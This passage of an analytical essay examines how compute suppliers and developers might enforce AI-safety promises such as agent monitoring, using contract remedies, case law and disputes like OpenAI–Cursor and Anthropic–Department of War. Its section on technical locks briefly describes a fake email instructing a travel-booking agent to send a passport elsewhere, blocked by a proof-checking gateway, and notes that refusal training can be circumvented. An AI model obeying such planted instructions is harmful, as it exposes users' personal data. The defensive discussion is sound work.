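The supplier has another route if the contract bans running agents without monitors. An English court that refuses an injunction can award damages instead, and may base them on a release fee. Suppose the supplier sues while the unmonitored agents are still running, and the judge won't stop them because hospitals depend on them. The judge could instead make the developer pay for permission to carry on. But the court must have had the power to consider an injunction when the claim began, and Lord Sumption thought that a claimant who had lost the chance of an injunction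 through delay could not claim its price. The supplier in the example, which found out in August, is probably too late to recover the 5 million.

### Making the developer give up its gain

The developer gains 18 million dollars from the breach. Courts can solve this problem by ordering the developer to give up that money, but they rarely will.

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Attorney General v. Blake and Another* (2000). George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published a memoir in breach of his promise of secrecy. The government had lost no money, but the court made him account for his profits. According to the Law Gazette's *Chancery law*, Lord Nicholls confined the remedy to exceptional cases and said a general guide was whether the claimant had a legitimate interest in preventing the profitable activity. Lord Sumption later explained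 in *One Step* that the government's interest in Blake's silence wasn't financial, so a remedy limited to financial loss would have been worthless.

A compute supplier would struggle to present itself in the same way, since its business is selling computing time. A government customer that obtained safety promises to protect the public would have a better claim, though it too would have to show its case was exceptional.

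In the United States, section 39 of the Restatement (Third) of Restitution and Unjust Enrichment supports making a party give up its profit from a deliberate breach when damages would not adequately protect the promisee. It counts money saved as profit, which matters here because the developer earned nothing from dropping its monitors. But Smith's *The Supreme Court's New Equity* calls the remedy "quite controversial" in contract law, partly because of the theory of efficient breach, which holds that a party should be free to break a contract and pay damages if everyone ends up at least as well off.

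The best American precedent is *Kansas v. Nebraska* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2015), in which Nebraska took more water from the Republican River than its compact with Kansas allowed. The Court noted that water was worth more on Nebraska's farmland than on Kansas's, so Nebraska could take it, pay for Kansas's loss and still profit. Nebraska argued that it had not acted deliberately, but the Court held that it had recklessly gambled with Kansas's rights, which was enough to justify awarding Kansas part of Nebraska's gain. According to SCOTUSblog's *Kansas v. Nebraska and Colorado*, Kansas received $3.7 million for its loss and another $1.8 million from Nebraska's gain, but no injunction.

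The AI developer is in Nebraska's position, because it can stop monitoring, pay the supplier its 1 million and keep the difference. But the Court was deciding a dispute between two states over a scarce natural resource, where it has wide powers to do what is fair. It also made Nebraska give up only part of its gain and gave no formula that another court could reuse. Justice Thomas's dissent called the award arbitrary, and Justice Scalia wrote separately to criticize the Restatement. A trial judge in an ordinary commercial case would have several reasons not to follow the decision.

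### Agreeing the sum in advance

The parties can avoid most of these difficulties by fixing a sum in the contract. If the developer agreed to pay 4 million dollars for each month without monitoring, six months would cost it 24 million, 6 million more than it saved.

That assumes the supplier finds out. If suppliers discover only half of such lapses, the developer pays an average of 12 million dollars to save 18 million, so the breach is still profitable. The developer would break even if it owed 6 million a month, which is the monthly saving of 3 million divided by the 50% chance of discovery.

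| Remedy | Developer pays if found out | Its gain or loss if found out | Its average gain if half of lapses come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary damages | $1 million | $17 million gain | $17.5 million |
| Price of permission | $5 million | $13 million gain | $15.5 million |
| Surrender of the whole saving | $18 million | None | $9 million |
| Agreed sum of $4 million a month | $24 million | $6 million loss | $6 million |
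| Agreed sum of $6 million a month | $36 million | $18 million loss | None |

The table leaves out legal costs and damage to the developer's reputation, which could easily exceed 1 million dollars. But taking the developer's whole gain doesn't deter it unless discovery is certain. If only one lapse in ten were discovered, the agreed sum would have to be 30 million dollars a month, or nearly a third of the rent.

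A court may refuse to enforce an agreed sum if it is a penalty. In *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015), the UK Supreme Court asked whether the sum is "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" that the innocent party has in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation. The court discussed a 1915 case in which the tyre maker Dunlop had charged dealers £5 for each tyre they sold below its list price. The charge was valid because undercutting threatened Dunlop's whole distribution system, even though a single cheap sale cost it nothing directly. In a case decided together with *Cavendish*, the court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had lost nothing.

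The supplier could argue that one customer's unwatched agents put every other customer's trust at risk, much as one cheap tyre threatened Dunlop's prices. The developer would object that 36 million dollars is 36 times the proven loss and twice what it saved, which looks like punishment, and a party has no legitimate interest in simply punishing the other. But the Supreme Court said that a deterrent isn't penal in itself, and presumed that well-advised parties of similar bargaining power are the best judges of what is legitimate. An English court would therefore probably uphold 6 million dollars a month, especially if the contract explained the reason for it. It is less clear whether protecting outsiders from danger would count as the supplier's own legitimate interest.

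Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, American courts ask whether an agreed sum is reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving it. If the chance of a 5 billion dollar incident is one in a thousand each month, as in the earlier example, and the supplier would have borne a fifth of the cost, its anticipated loss would be 1 million dollars a month. An agreed sum of 6 million would probably be unenforceable, and the supplier could then recover only its ordinary damages of 1 million for the whole period.

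An American supplier would do better to ask for 3 million a month, the market price of the monitoring it didn't get. It could defend that figure as an estimate of a loss that is hard to prove, although the developer could reply that the supplier never bought the monitoring elsewhere. That sum wouldn't deter a developer with a 50% chance of avoiding detection, so the supplier would also need to catch more lapses. If audits found 90% of them, the break-even sum would fall to about 3.3 million.

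| Legal system | Test for an agreed sum | Likely fate of 6 million dollars a month |
|---|---|---|
| England | Out of all proportion to a legitimate interest | Probably valid |
| United States | Reasonable against anticipated or actual loss | Probably a penalty |
| France | The judge may reduce a manifestly excessive sum | Valid, but perhaps reduced |
| Germany, in a contract negotiated between companies | The usual power to reduce penalties does not apply | Probably valid |
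| India | The English test, since December 2025 | Probably valid |

The Indian entry relies on *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), which reports that the Indian Supreme Court adopted the *Cavendish* test and upheld an interest rate of 36% on a commercial debt. German courts are stricter with standard terms. Bauer cites a construction case in which the court limited a penalty in such terms to about 5% of the contract price. The $36 million in the example would be 1% of the model contract's $3.6 billion.

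### A model of the highest enforceable penalty

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, also formally models how large a penalty courts will enforce when a company promises to keep humans able to check and override its AI. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a client can't tell from the output whether the people overseeing a system are still competent to do so. In the model, a provider shows that its overseers are competent by agreeing to pay a large penalty if an error gets through.

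The payment has to exceed the client's loss because the client can't always prove the error. Suppose a client could normally prove 85% of errors, but the reviewer uses an AI model similar to the one that made the mistake, which cuts that share by 40%, to 51%. The client then needs about 1.96 times its loss on each proven error to break even on average. The 6 million dollars a month was calculated the same way. The payment also can't exceed what the provider is able to pay.

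Bauer then assumes that a court will enforce a penalty above the client's loss only if it recognises human oversight as a legitimate interest, and that it will do so only where such penalties would let clients tell good providers from bad ones. Whether they would depends on what everybody expects courts to enforce, so expectations reinforce themselves. With Bauer's figures for England, if companies expect courts to enforce more than about 1.77 times the loss, the expected limit rises to four times the loss. If they expect less, it falls to the loss itself. Under American law, the limit stays at the loss whatever anyone expects.

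Bauer applies this to insurers' decision in January 2026 to exclude generative AI from some liability cover. If the exclusion left providers able to pay only 1.5 times a job's value for three or more periods, the English limit would fall to the amount of the loss and stay there even after insurers restored the cover.

The model helps show why enforceability, proof and ability to pay have to be considered together, but its predictions about courts are speculative. Bauer knows of no judgment that recognises human oversight as a legitimate interest, and chose the model's figures rather than estimating them from data. A program has checked some of the proofs, but this does not test whether judges reason as the model assumes. The English figure of four times comes from a lender's default interest rate, and Bauer accepts that it shows what one court allowed, not the most that any court would allow.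 The model also measures penalties as multiples of loss, so it does not easily fit the car park case, where the charge was valid although the loss was zero.

Bauer notes that the English penalty rule covers only sums payable on breach, so parties may be able to avoid it by drafting the sum as part of the price.

### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause, proposed in 2020, is a pledge by an AI developer to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous, such as more than 1% of the world's economic output. One criticism is that an English court could not give the promisee an adequate remedy.

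Suppose the developer breaks the pledge before the profits arrive, by selling its most promising technology to a company that has made no such promise. The promisee must then prove the value of profits that don't exist yet. English courts estimate the chance of a future gain but ignore one that is only "remote speculation", and a judge might well treat profits on that scale as speculation. The court might also refuse to order performance, because the pledge is a promise to pay money, because the developer received nothing in return, or because an innocent buyer already owns the technology. A developer that considers only money will therefore usually prefer the risk of having to pay, say, 10% of its extreme profits or less to the certainty of paying the full 10%.

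The point about incentives also applies to safety duties. In the six-month example, the developer saves 18 million dollars and expects to pay half a million dollars in ordinary damages. It also holds most of the evidence, as the developer would under the Windfall Clause.

The other steps carry over less well. The supplier can use logs to prove that the developer missed last month's monitoring, and it doesn't have to forecast the economy. It also provides computing power in return for the developer's promise, so the promise isn't a gift. The promise is to monitor rather than to pay money. The step that relies on a promise to pay money may be weak even for the Windfall Clause, because in *Beswick* the House of Lords ordered the nephew to pay his aunt when damages would have been nominal.

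The parties could try to protect claims under the Windfall Clause by agreeing in the contract that a windfall is not remote speculation. A court might treat that as a penalty, since the developer could owe billions for a profit that would probably never have come. An agreed sum of $6 million a month is much easier to defend because it is 6% of the rent in the model contract. But a supplier that claimed damages for the added chance of a catastrophe after a harmless lapse would face much the same objection as the Windfall Clause's promisee.

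### Taking security before anything goes wrong

Even if an agreed sum is valid, the supplier still has to collect it, possibly after years of litigation. The supplier can instead ask for security, which puts money within its reach before any breach.

In an escrow, a neutral party such as a bank holds the money. The developer might deposit 36 million dollars, and the bank would pay out 6 million for each month in which the auditor certified that monitoring had stopped. If the developer could have earned 5 percentage points more elsewhere, the deposit would cost it 1.8 million dollars a year, and it would probably want a lower rent in return. The size of the deposit must still be justifiable. *Cavendish* cites a Jamaican land sale in which a buyer stood to lose a 25% deposit, when 10% was customary. The sellers couldn't justify the larger sum, so they couldn't keep it.

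A bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay if the developer defaults, so the developer pays a fee and doesn't have to tie up the whole amount. Under an on-demand bond, the bank pays when the supplier makes a demand in the right form, and the parties argue about the breach afterwards. Under a conditional bond, the supplier has to prove the breach first. Developers have good reason to resist on-demand bonds, particularly when the supplier is also a competitor, but the parties could require the demand to include the auditor's certificate.

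Withholding fees is simple for a customer. The developer could keep back 2 million dollars a month until an engineer certified that the supplier had kept the site secure under promise 6. The supplier can't do this for promise 1, because the developer is the one paying. It could instead raise the rent from 100 million to 106 million dollars a month and give a 6 million rebate for every month in which the auditor certified the monitoring:

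> The monthly fee is $106 million. The Supplier will credit $6 million against the next invoice if the Auditor certifies that the Developer met the standard in Exhibit C throughout the month.

With the rebate, the supplier no longer has to discover a lapse, prove it and sue, because a developer that can't produce the certificate pays more. A developer could still fool the auditor, so the rebate has to be large enough to allow for that. In England the clause has a fair chance of escaping the penalty rule because it sets a price, though judges look at substance as well as labels. An American judge might be more suspicious if nobody expected the developer to pay 106 million.

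Insurance mainly protects the supplier and outsiders after an incident, when the developer couldn't pay a large claim itself. It seldom covers deliberate wrongdoing, and it wouldn't pay anything for a six-month breach that harmed nobody. It can also weaken the developer's incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. An insurer can correct for this by inspecting the developer's monitoring and charging more when it is poor. Bauer's related work suggests that if the insurer doesn't check, even a large policy gives clients no information about the provider. The supplier should therefore ask to see the policy's limit, the insurer's conditions, and whether they exclude generative AI.

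## What can the parties do without going to court?

A supplier that holds a deposit, or that charges a higher rent and gives a rebate for good monitoring, can collect money without suing. It may also be able to restrict the service, for example by switching off the chips. Lawyers call such steps self-help. They are much faster than a lawsuit, but a company that takes one without the right to do so breaks the contract.

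### Ending, pausing or taking over the work

The most drastic step is to end the contract for the other side's material breach. Under section 241 of the American Restatement, courts consider how much of the expected benefit the innocent party has lost, whether money would make up for it, how likely the other side is to fix the problem, and whether the other side acted in good faith. An English court asks whether the broken term was a "condition", a term so important that any breach justifies ending the contract. For most other terms, the breach must deprive the innocent party of substantially the whole benefit of the contract.

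The missing night shift in the model contract would probably fail both tests, because the supplier agreed to rent out chips and is still being paid for them. A supplier that wants to be able to end the contract over safety should therefore list in it the breaches that count as material, such as leaving agents without monitors for more than 24 hours in a month or giving the auditor false logs.

A right to terminate on notice avoids this argument, since the party leaving doesn't need a reason. But the same right lets a supplier leave because somebody else has offered more money, as SpaceX's 90-day exit from its deal with Anthropic showed.

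Suspension stops the service until the other side fixes the problem but leaves the contract in place. Article 1219 of the French Civil Code lets a party withhold its performance if the other side's failure is serious enough, and American law has a similar rule for material breaches. English law has no general right to suspend, so a supplier there needs a clause that grants one.

A step-in right lets one party take over a task that the other has failed to do, usually at the other's expense. Such rights are common in outsourcing and infrastructure contracts. In the model contract, the supplier could hire a security firm to monitor the developer's agents for 2 million dollars a month and add the cost to the next invoice. Because the firm would need access to the developer's systems, the parties should choose an independent firm when they sign the contract, and the developer should set up the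 firm's accounts in advance. The contract should also say who is liable if the firm misses an attack, since a supplier that takes over monitoring may share the blame.

Finally, a party with good reason to expect a serious breach can sometimes demand assurance that the other side will perform. Under section 251 of the Restatement, a party that gives no adequate assurance within a reasonable time is treated as having refused to perform. New York's highest court accepted such a demand in *Norcon v. Niagara Mohawk* (1998), which concerned a 25-year contract to supply electricity. English law has no general equivalent. The right could help with the supplier's biggest problem, its lack of information. If an engineer who had just resigned told the supplier that nobody worked nights any more, the supplier could demand the logs and a signed explanation without first proving a breach. But the expected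 breach must be serious enough to justify ending the contract, so here too the supplier needs a clause that covers smaller lapses.

Whichever step the supplier prefers, it should not wait too long, because a party that learns of a breach and carries on as normal may lose the right to terminate for it. A supplier that keeps sending monthly invoices should state in writing that it reserves its rights.

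### The cost of ending a contract wrongly

In *Walker & Co. v. Harrison* (1957), a Michigan dry cleaner rented a neon sign for 36 months from a company that also promised to maintain it. After somebody threw a tomato at the sign, the cleaner rang repeatedly to have it cleaned, got no response and stopped paying. The state's Supreme Court held that the failure to clean the sign was not a material breach, so the cleaner had broken the contract by refusing to pay and owed the rest of the rent. The court warned that deciding for oneself that the other side has committed a material breach is "fraught with peril".

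If a party wrongly withholds performance, the other side may be able to end the contract even if the first party acted on legal advice. In *Federal Commerce v Molena Alpha* (1979), shipowners in a payment dispute with their customers took legal advice, then told their captains to stop issuing documents the customers needed. The owners sincerely believed they were entitled to do this, but the House of Lords held that they were not and that the customers could end the contracts.

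Suppose the supplier in the model contract terminates after eight months over the missing night shift. If a court later decides that the breach wasn't material, the supplier owes the developer the extra cost of renting chips elsewhere, 840 million dollars at the prices in the earlier example. A supplier that was 80% sure that the breach was material would still have an expected loss of 168 million. A developer that wrongly terminated after chip prices had fallen to 60 million a month would owe the supplier about 1.1 billion.

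When chips are scarce, a supplier also has a reason to look for a breach. If it terminates rightfully and rents the chips to somebody else for 130 million a month, it gains the same 840 million. A developer should therefore resist any clause that lets the supplier terminate for a small lapse, and insist on time to fix the problem. The developer also needs time to move to another supplier. WilmerHale's *Data Center Outsourcing* (2026) advises that termination rights in data centre contracts should reflect how hard the facilities and equipment are to replace.

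### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor makes a tool for writing code with AI models from several developers. In June 2026, SpaceX agreed to buy the company for 60 billion dollars in shares, and the purchase closed on 14 August, according to the newsletter AI Central.

Two weeks later, on 28 August, OpenAI notified SpaceX that it would wind down its contract to supply Cursor with models, and proposed 12 November as the cut-off date. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It cited two companies that had since become part of SpaceX. It wrote that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken its contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. According to AI Central, Musk admitted that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training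 data, and called this standard practice in the industry.

Neither complaint was about Cursor, which had been OpenAI's customer for nearly four years. OpenAI didn't need a complaint to cancel, because its contract had a change-of-control clause that gave it a limited period to do so after Cursor's ownership changed. It gave the maximum notice the contract allowed, 76 days, and said that Cursor would get no new models during that time.

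The threat may not have hurt SpaceX much. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models handled about 5% of its users' traffic, and individual programmers could still have connected their own OpenAI accounts. The same day, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

OpenAI extended access on 12 November instead of cutting it off, and gave no new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the product Grok Build. Reuters (2026) reported that the agreement includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use OpenAI's models and their outputs, and that OpenAI is also improving its own safeguards. Grok Build gets the GPT-6 family of models, including Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model.

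Neither company has published the protections or the price. Given Musk's admission, the reference to outputs suggests a tighter ban on using them to train SpaceX's models, but that is a guess. It isn't known whether OpenAI can audit Grok Build, whether SpaceX pays a fixed sum for a breach, or how quickly OpenAI can now cut it off. OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic repeats TechCrunch's theories that OpenAI wanted the revenue before its stock market listing and that SpaceX hoped to rent data centres to OpenAI.

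The notice probably helped OpenAI get new terms in about three months without having to prove anything to a judge. But OpenAI ended up supplying more powerful models to the company it had said it couldn't trust, so it is hard to tell how much the outcome had to do with safety.

In June 2025, Anthropic restricted access to Claude for Windsurf, another coding tool, amid reports that OpenAI might buy the company. Two months later it revoked OpenAI's own access after finding that OpenAI's employees had used Claude for internal benchmarking before a major launch. AI Central treats both as enforcement of Anthropic's ban on using its models to build competing AI systems. That explanation fits OpenAI better than Windsurf, because these reports mention no misuse of Claude by Windsurf, only its possible sale to OpenAI. In all three disputes, the developer was at least partly protecting itself against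 a rival, and none of them was over a failure to monitor agents or report an incident.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

In the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the customer could do far more on its own than the supplier could. The Department had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's usage policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the policy a "purely contractual limit". Anthropic couldn't see the Department's prompts, so it might never have known if the Department had broken the policy. It also couldn't alter or shut down a model once the Department had deployed it.

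In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two bans. The blogger thezvi (2026) reported in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that the parties came close to agreeing. One obstacle was that the Department wanted to promise to keep the ability to override or disable the AI "as appropriate", and Anthropic's lawyers feared that this phrase would let the Department decide that no override was appropriate.

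On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence contracts, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He also said that Anthropic would keep serving the Department for up to six months. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, the Department's chief negotiator told Anthropic's chief executive in an email about the contract, "I think we are very close here."

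The Department had used two different statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

| | Federal trial court in California | Federal appeal court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Statute | Covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
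| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, two to one |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

The D.C. Circuit's majority held that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that manipulation did not require a bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter deployed models, but the majority thought it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Katsas describing Anthropic as "willing and able to enforce contractual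 restrictions through model training". Judge Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been concerned with threats such as foreign sabotage, rather than with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Department dislikes may lead to a designation (brief quoted in MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government urged the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had still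 not decided, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Until it does, the Department can keep barring its contractors from using Claude in their work for it.

Neither court had to decide whether anyone had broken the usage limits, so the rulings are not precedents for enforcing a safety promise. They do affect how a developer might protect one. The developer may be unable to check whether a limit written only into the contract is being followed, but if the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, training the limit into the model can give the government grounds to exclude the developer.

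### Why a contractor can't easily stop work for a government

A company that sells to the US government usually can't stop work over a breach the way it could with a private customer. Standard federal procurement clauses require a contractor to keep working while the parties resolve a dispute. A contractor that stops anyway risks a termination for default, which could count against it when it bids for other contracts.

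The government has much more freedom. It can normally terminate for convenience, paying for the work done but not for the profit the contractor expected on the rest. If it wrongly terminates for default, the termination counts as one for convenience under the standard clause. The supplier in the model contract would owe $840 million for the same mistake.

OpenAI says it could terminate its agreement with the Department if the Department broke the terms, but whether it could do so quickly depends on clauses it has not published. Some defence technology deals are "other transactions", which fall outside most procurement rules, so OpenAI may have negotiated a better exit than the standard one. Even then, the government could threaten to use the Defense Production Act, as it did with Anthropic. A developer that wants to be able to stop should therefore negotiate for a right to suspend specific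 uses, with a handover period long enough to avoid endangering soldiers.

### Compute suppliers as enforcers

In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* proposed four ways for compute suppliers to help governments enforce AI rules. The table applies these ways to the model contract.

| Role | What the supplier could do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protect models and data from thieves (promise 6) | Few, since suppliers already sell this |
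| Record keeper | Record who used how many chips, and for how long | Promises of confidentiality |
| Verifier | Detect a large training run (promise 4) | Can't confirm that an evaluation took place without seeing the customer's code and data |
| Enforcer | Cut off a customer that breaks the rules | Lost revenue, and contracts that forbid it |

The proposal compares suppliers to airlines, which must check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and to banks, which must keep records and block illegal payments. In both industries the law binds every competitor, so an airline that refuses to board a passenger doesn't lose him to a rival with looser rules.

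Compute suppliers have no comparable protection. The proposal built on President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to make suppliers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained very capable models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. No supplier is publicly known to have taken on all four roles since, and the May 2025 agreement between OpenAI and CoreWeave barred CoreWeave from suspending or terminating the service over misuse.

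CoreWeave's position is commercially understandable. A supplier that cuts off a developer loses the rent and may make other developers worry that it will do the same to them. The developer can also move to a supplier that asks fewer questions, in which case the cutoff makes nobody safer.

A supplier that competes with its customer may enforce safety obligations too eagerly. SpaceX could hurt Anthropic's business by suspending Claude over a minor lapse, and Anthropic would find it hard to prove that safety wasn't the real reason. A supplier that owns shares in its customer, as Amazon does in Anthropic, is biased toward enforcing too little.

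The threat is also too severe for most breaches. Suppose the developer's agents bring in 120 million dollars a month, or 4 million a day, and the night shift costs 1 million a month. Switching off the agents for a single day would cost the developer four times what it saves in a month by dropping the shift, and would disrupt innocent customers. The developer can guess that the supplier won't do this over a missing shift, so the threat does little to keep the shift running.

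### Locks instead of promises

A technical lock prevents a breach, so nobody has to detect one or decide how to respond. Training a model to refuse is one such lock, but it is unreliable because people sometimes get models to do what they were trained to refuse. Researchers have proposed stricter locks.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a system in which the parties write the limits on an AI agent in a formal language that a computer can check. The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which is its only route to the outside world. For each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action stays within the limits, and the Airlock carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

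In the main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, send the family's passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, but the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. Later, a fake email tells the agent to send the passport to a different address. The Airlock blocks that too, without having to recognise the email as fake, because the address isn't on the list of permitted recipients.

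In the model contract, a similar system could require every agent to prove that it was connecting only to computers on an approved list. An agent that tried to break into a hospital's network would be unable to connect, even if no one was watching. The parties would still have to describe correctly what each tool can do. For example, if the approved list included an email service, an agent might send a hospital employee a malicious attachment without breaking any rule.

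Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms. Checking some limits also takes judgement, such as deciding whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, which can be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as the truth. This settles the question quickly, but the contract is then only as reliable as the expert. The system has published code and proofs, but the paper develops it for one agent under one contract, a much simpler setting than a cluster running thousands of agents.

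Locks on the chips themselves are further off. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses a proposed processor that would sit beside each AI chip and check or limit what the chip does. The paper considers its use in agreements between countries, but a supplier could use the same device to enforce promise 4. The chips would not continue a training run past 20 million chip-hours until the evaluator had entered a code.

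Companies already sell or are developing some of the components, according to Aarne and Petrie, who doubt that existing commercial designs are secure enough for high-stakes use. Chip makers are in a hurry, and buyers can rarely judge security. They suggest that an international body test about one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker had slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would include at least one of them about 63% of the time. With ten compromised devices, the chance would be only 1%. Such testing may deter someone who needs thousands of chips for a secret training run, but someone trying to steal a model might need only one compromised device.

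| Lock | How far along it is | What it can enforce | What it can't judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | In use | Bans on broad types of request, imperfectly | Whether a particular request is legitimate |
| Proof-checked actions | Published code and proofs | Spending limits, approved contacts | Whether the parties chose the right limits |
| Limits built into chips | Mostly proposed | The size of a training run | Whether the evaluator's report is any good |

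A lock also can't make exceptions. If a hospital relied on the developer's agents and the evaluator's office had burned down, a sensible supplier would give the developer another week, but a chip would stop. The contract should name someone who can override the lock. It should also specify who pays when the lock stops something the contract allowed, because that is a wrongful suspension even if no human decided on it.

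### A ladder for the model contract

The supplier needs responses that are stronger than a warning letter but less drastic than switching off the cluster. The steps below are for promise 1 and use the rebate and auditor suggested earlier. The costs assume that the developer's agents earn 4 million dollars a day and that half of this depends on access to outside networks.

| Step | When the supplier may take it | What it may do | Cost to the developer |
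|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has a credible report of a lapse, or logs are missing | Demand the logs and a signed explanation within five business days | Almost none |
| 2 | The auditor confirms the lapse, or the developer doesn't answer | Withhold that month's rebate and require a repair within ten days | 6 million dollars |
| 3 | The developer misses the deadline | Bring in the standby monitoring firm | Another 2 million a month |
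| 4 | The developer keeps the firm out, or lapses again within six months | Cut the agents off from outside networks and block large training runs | About 2 million a day |
| 5 | Step 4 has lasted 14 days | Suspend all agents | About 4 million a day |
| 6 | Step 5 has lasted 30 days, or an officer has falsified logs | Terminate, with a six-month handover | Up to 840 million in higher rent |

Most developers would probably restore the night shift at step 2, because losing one rebate costs six times as much as a month of night shifts. The later steps matter mainly because the developer knows they exist, but step 3 also gets the agents watched even if the developer refuses to cooperate on anything else.

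The developer should keep paying rent during steps 4 and 5, as OpenAI must when its breach is the sole cause of certain suspensions by CoreWeave. Otherwise each day of a full suspension could cost the supplier $3.3 million, and it would hesitate to suspend. But a supplier that loses nothing by suspending may do it too readily, particularly if it is a competitor. An independent expert should therefore decide within a few days whether the conditions for steps 4 to 6 are met, and the parties should follow that decision until a court or arbitrator says otherwise. British construction law has a similar process, called adjudication, which normally takes up to 28 days.

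An attack in progress can't wait for an expert, or for steps 1 to 3:

> If the Supplier reasonably believes that an Agent is attacking an outside system, it may cut off that Agent's network access at once. It will tell the Developer within one hour, and will restore access after 72 hours unless the Expert has confirmed that the danger continues. If the Supplier acted in good faith but was mistaken, it will refund the fees for the affected chips and owe nothing more.

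The last sentence deals with the problem in *Walker*. Without it, a supplier that saw what looked like an attack on a hospital would have to weigh the hospital's safety against the damages it might owe for a false alarm. The clause protects the developer by setting a 72-hour limit and covering only the agent in question.

The other promises need fewer steps. A developer that files an incident report late under promise 2 could lose that month's rebate. If the developer falls below 20 safety engineers under promise 3, the standby firm could fill the gap until it hires more. Under promise 4, the supplier would block the run immediately, because a training run can finish before the supplier has worked through the earlier steps. A developer that shuts out the evaluator under promise 5 should lose the right to start large runs until it lets the evaluator in.

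The developer needs its own series of escalating remedies for promise 6, the supplier's duty to secure the site. It could first demand the intrusion logs, then pay part of the rent into escrow until an engineer certified the repair. Next, it could send its own guards, though only to the rooms that hold its chips, because the supplier has other customers. If that failed, it could move its most valuable models elsewhere and stop paying for the chips left behind. A developer that has promised a minimum spend, as Anthropic has to Amazon, would need an exception to that minimum.

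## Who may enforce the duty, and does it survive a sale, an insolvency or a government order?

Only the supplier and the developer can take those steps, because under the rule of privity only the parties to a contract can enforce it. If an unwatched agent breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital can't demand the logs or stop the agents. English and American law both make exceptions to privity, but safety duties rarely fit them.

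### Outsiders who benefit from a promise

American courts let an outsider sue on a contract if it is an "intended beneficiary". Under section 302 of the Restatement, it must show that giving it a right to performance would carry out the parties' intentions. It must also show either that the promisee meant it to benefit from the promise or that performance would pay money the promisee owed it. Anyone else who stands to gain is an incidental beneficiary and can't sue.

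Members of the public usually count as incidental beneficiaries. In *H. R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had agreed with a city in New York State to supply its fire hydrants. A building caught fire, the hydrants allegedly lacked pressure, and the fire spread and destroyed Moch's warehouse. The state's highest court dismissed Moch's claim because Chief Judge Cardozo thought it unlikely that the company had meant to accept such a crushing liability to every resident. A judge could reason the same way if outsiders claimed that a developer, by spending 1 million dollars a month on a night shift, had agreed to cover 5 billion dollars of harm.

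*Astra USA v. Santa Clara County* (2011) also blocked a claim by a non-party to a contract. Drug makers that want Medicaid, the public health programme for poorer Americans, to cover their products must sign a standard agreement with the federal government that caps the prices they charge certain clinics. Santa Clara County, which ran some of those clinics, sued nine companies for overcharging. The US Supreme Court held that the county could not sue, because the agreement only repeated what the statute required and Congress had left enforcement of the statute to the government. Allowing a claim on the agreement would in effect have let the county enforce the statute.

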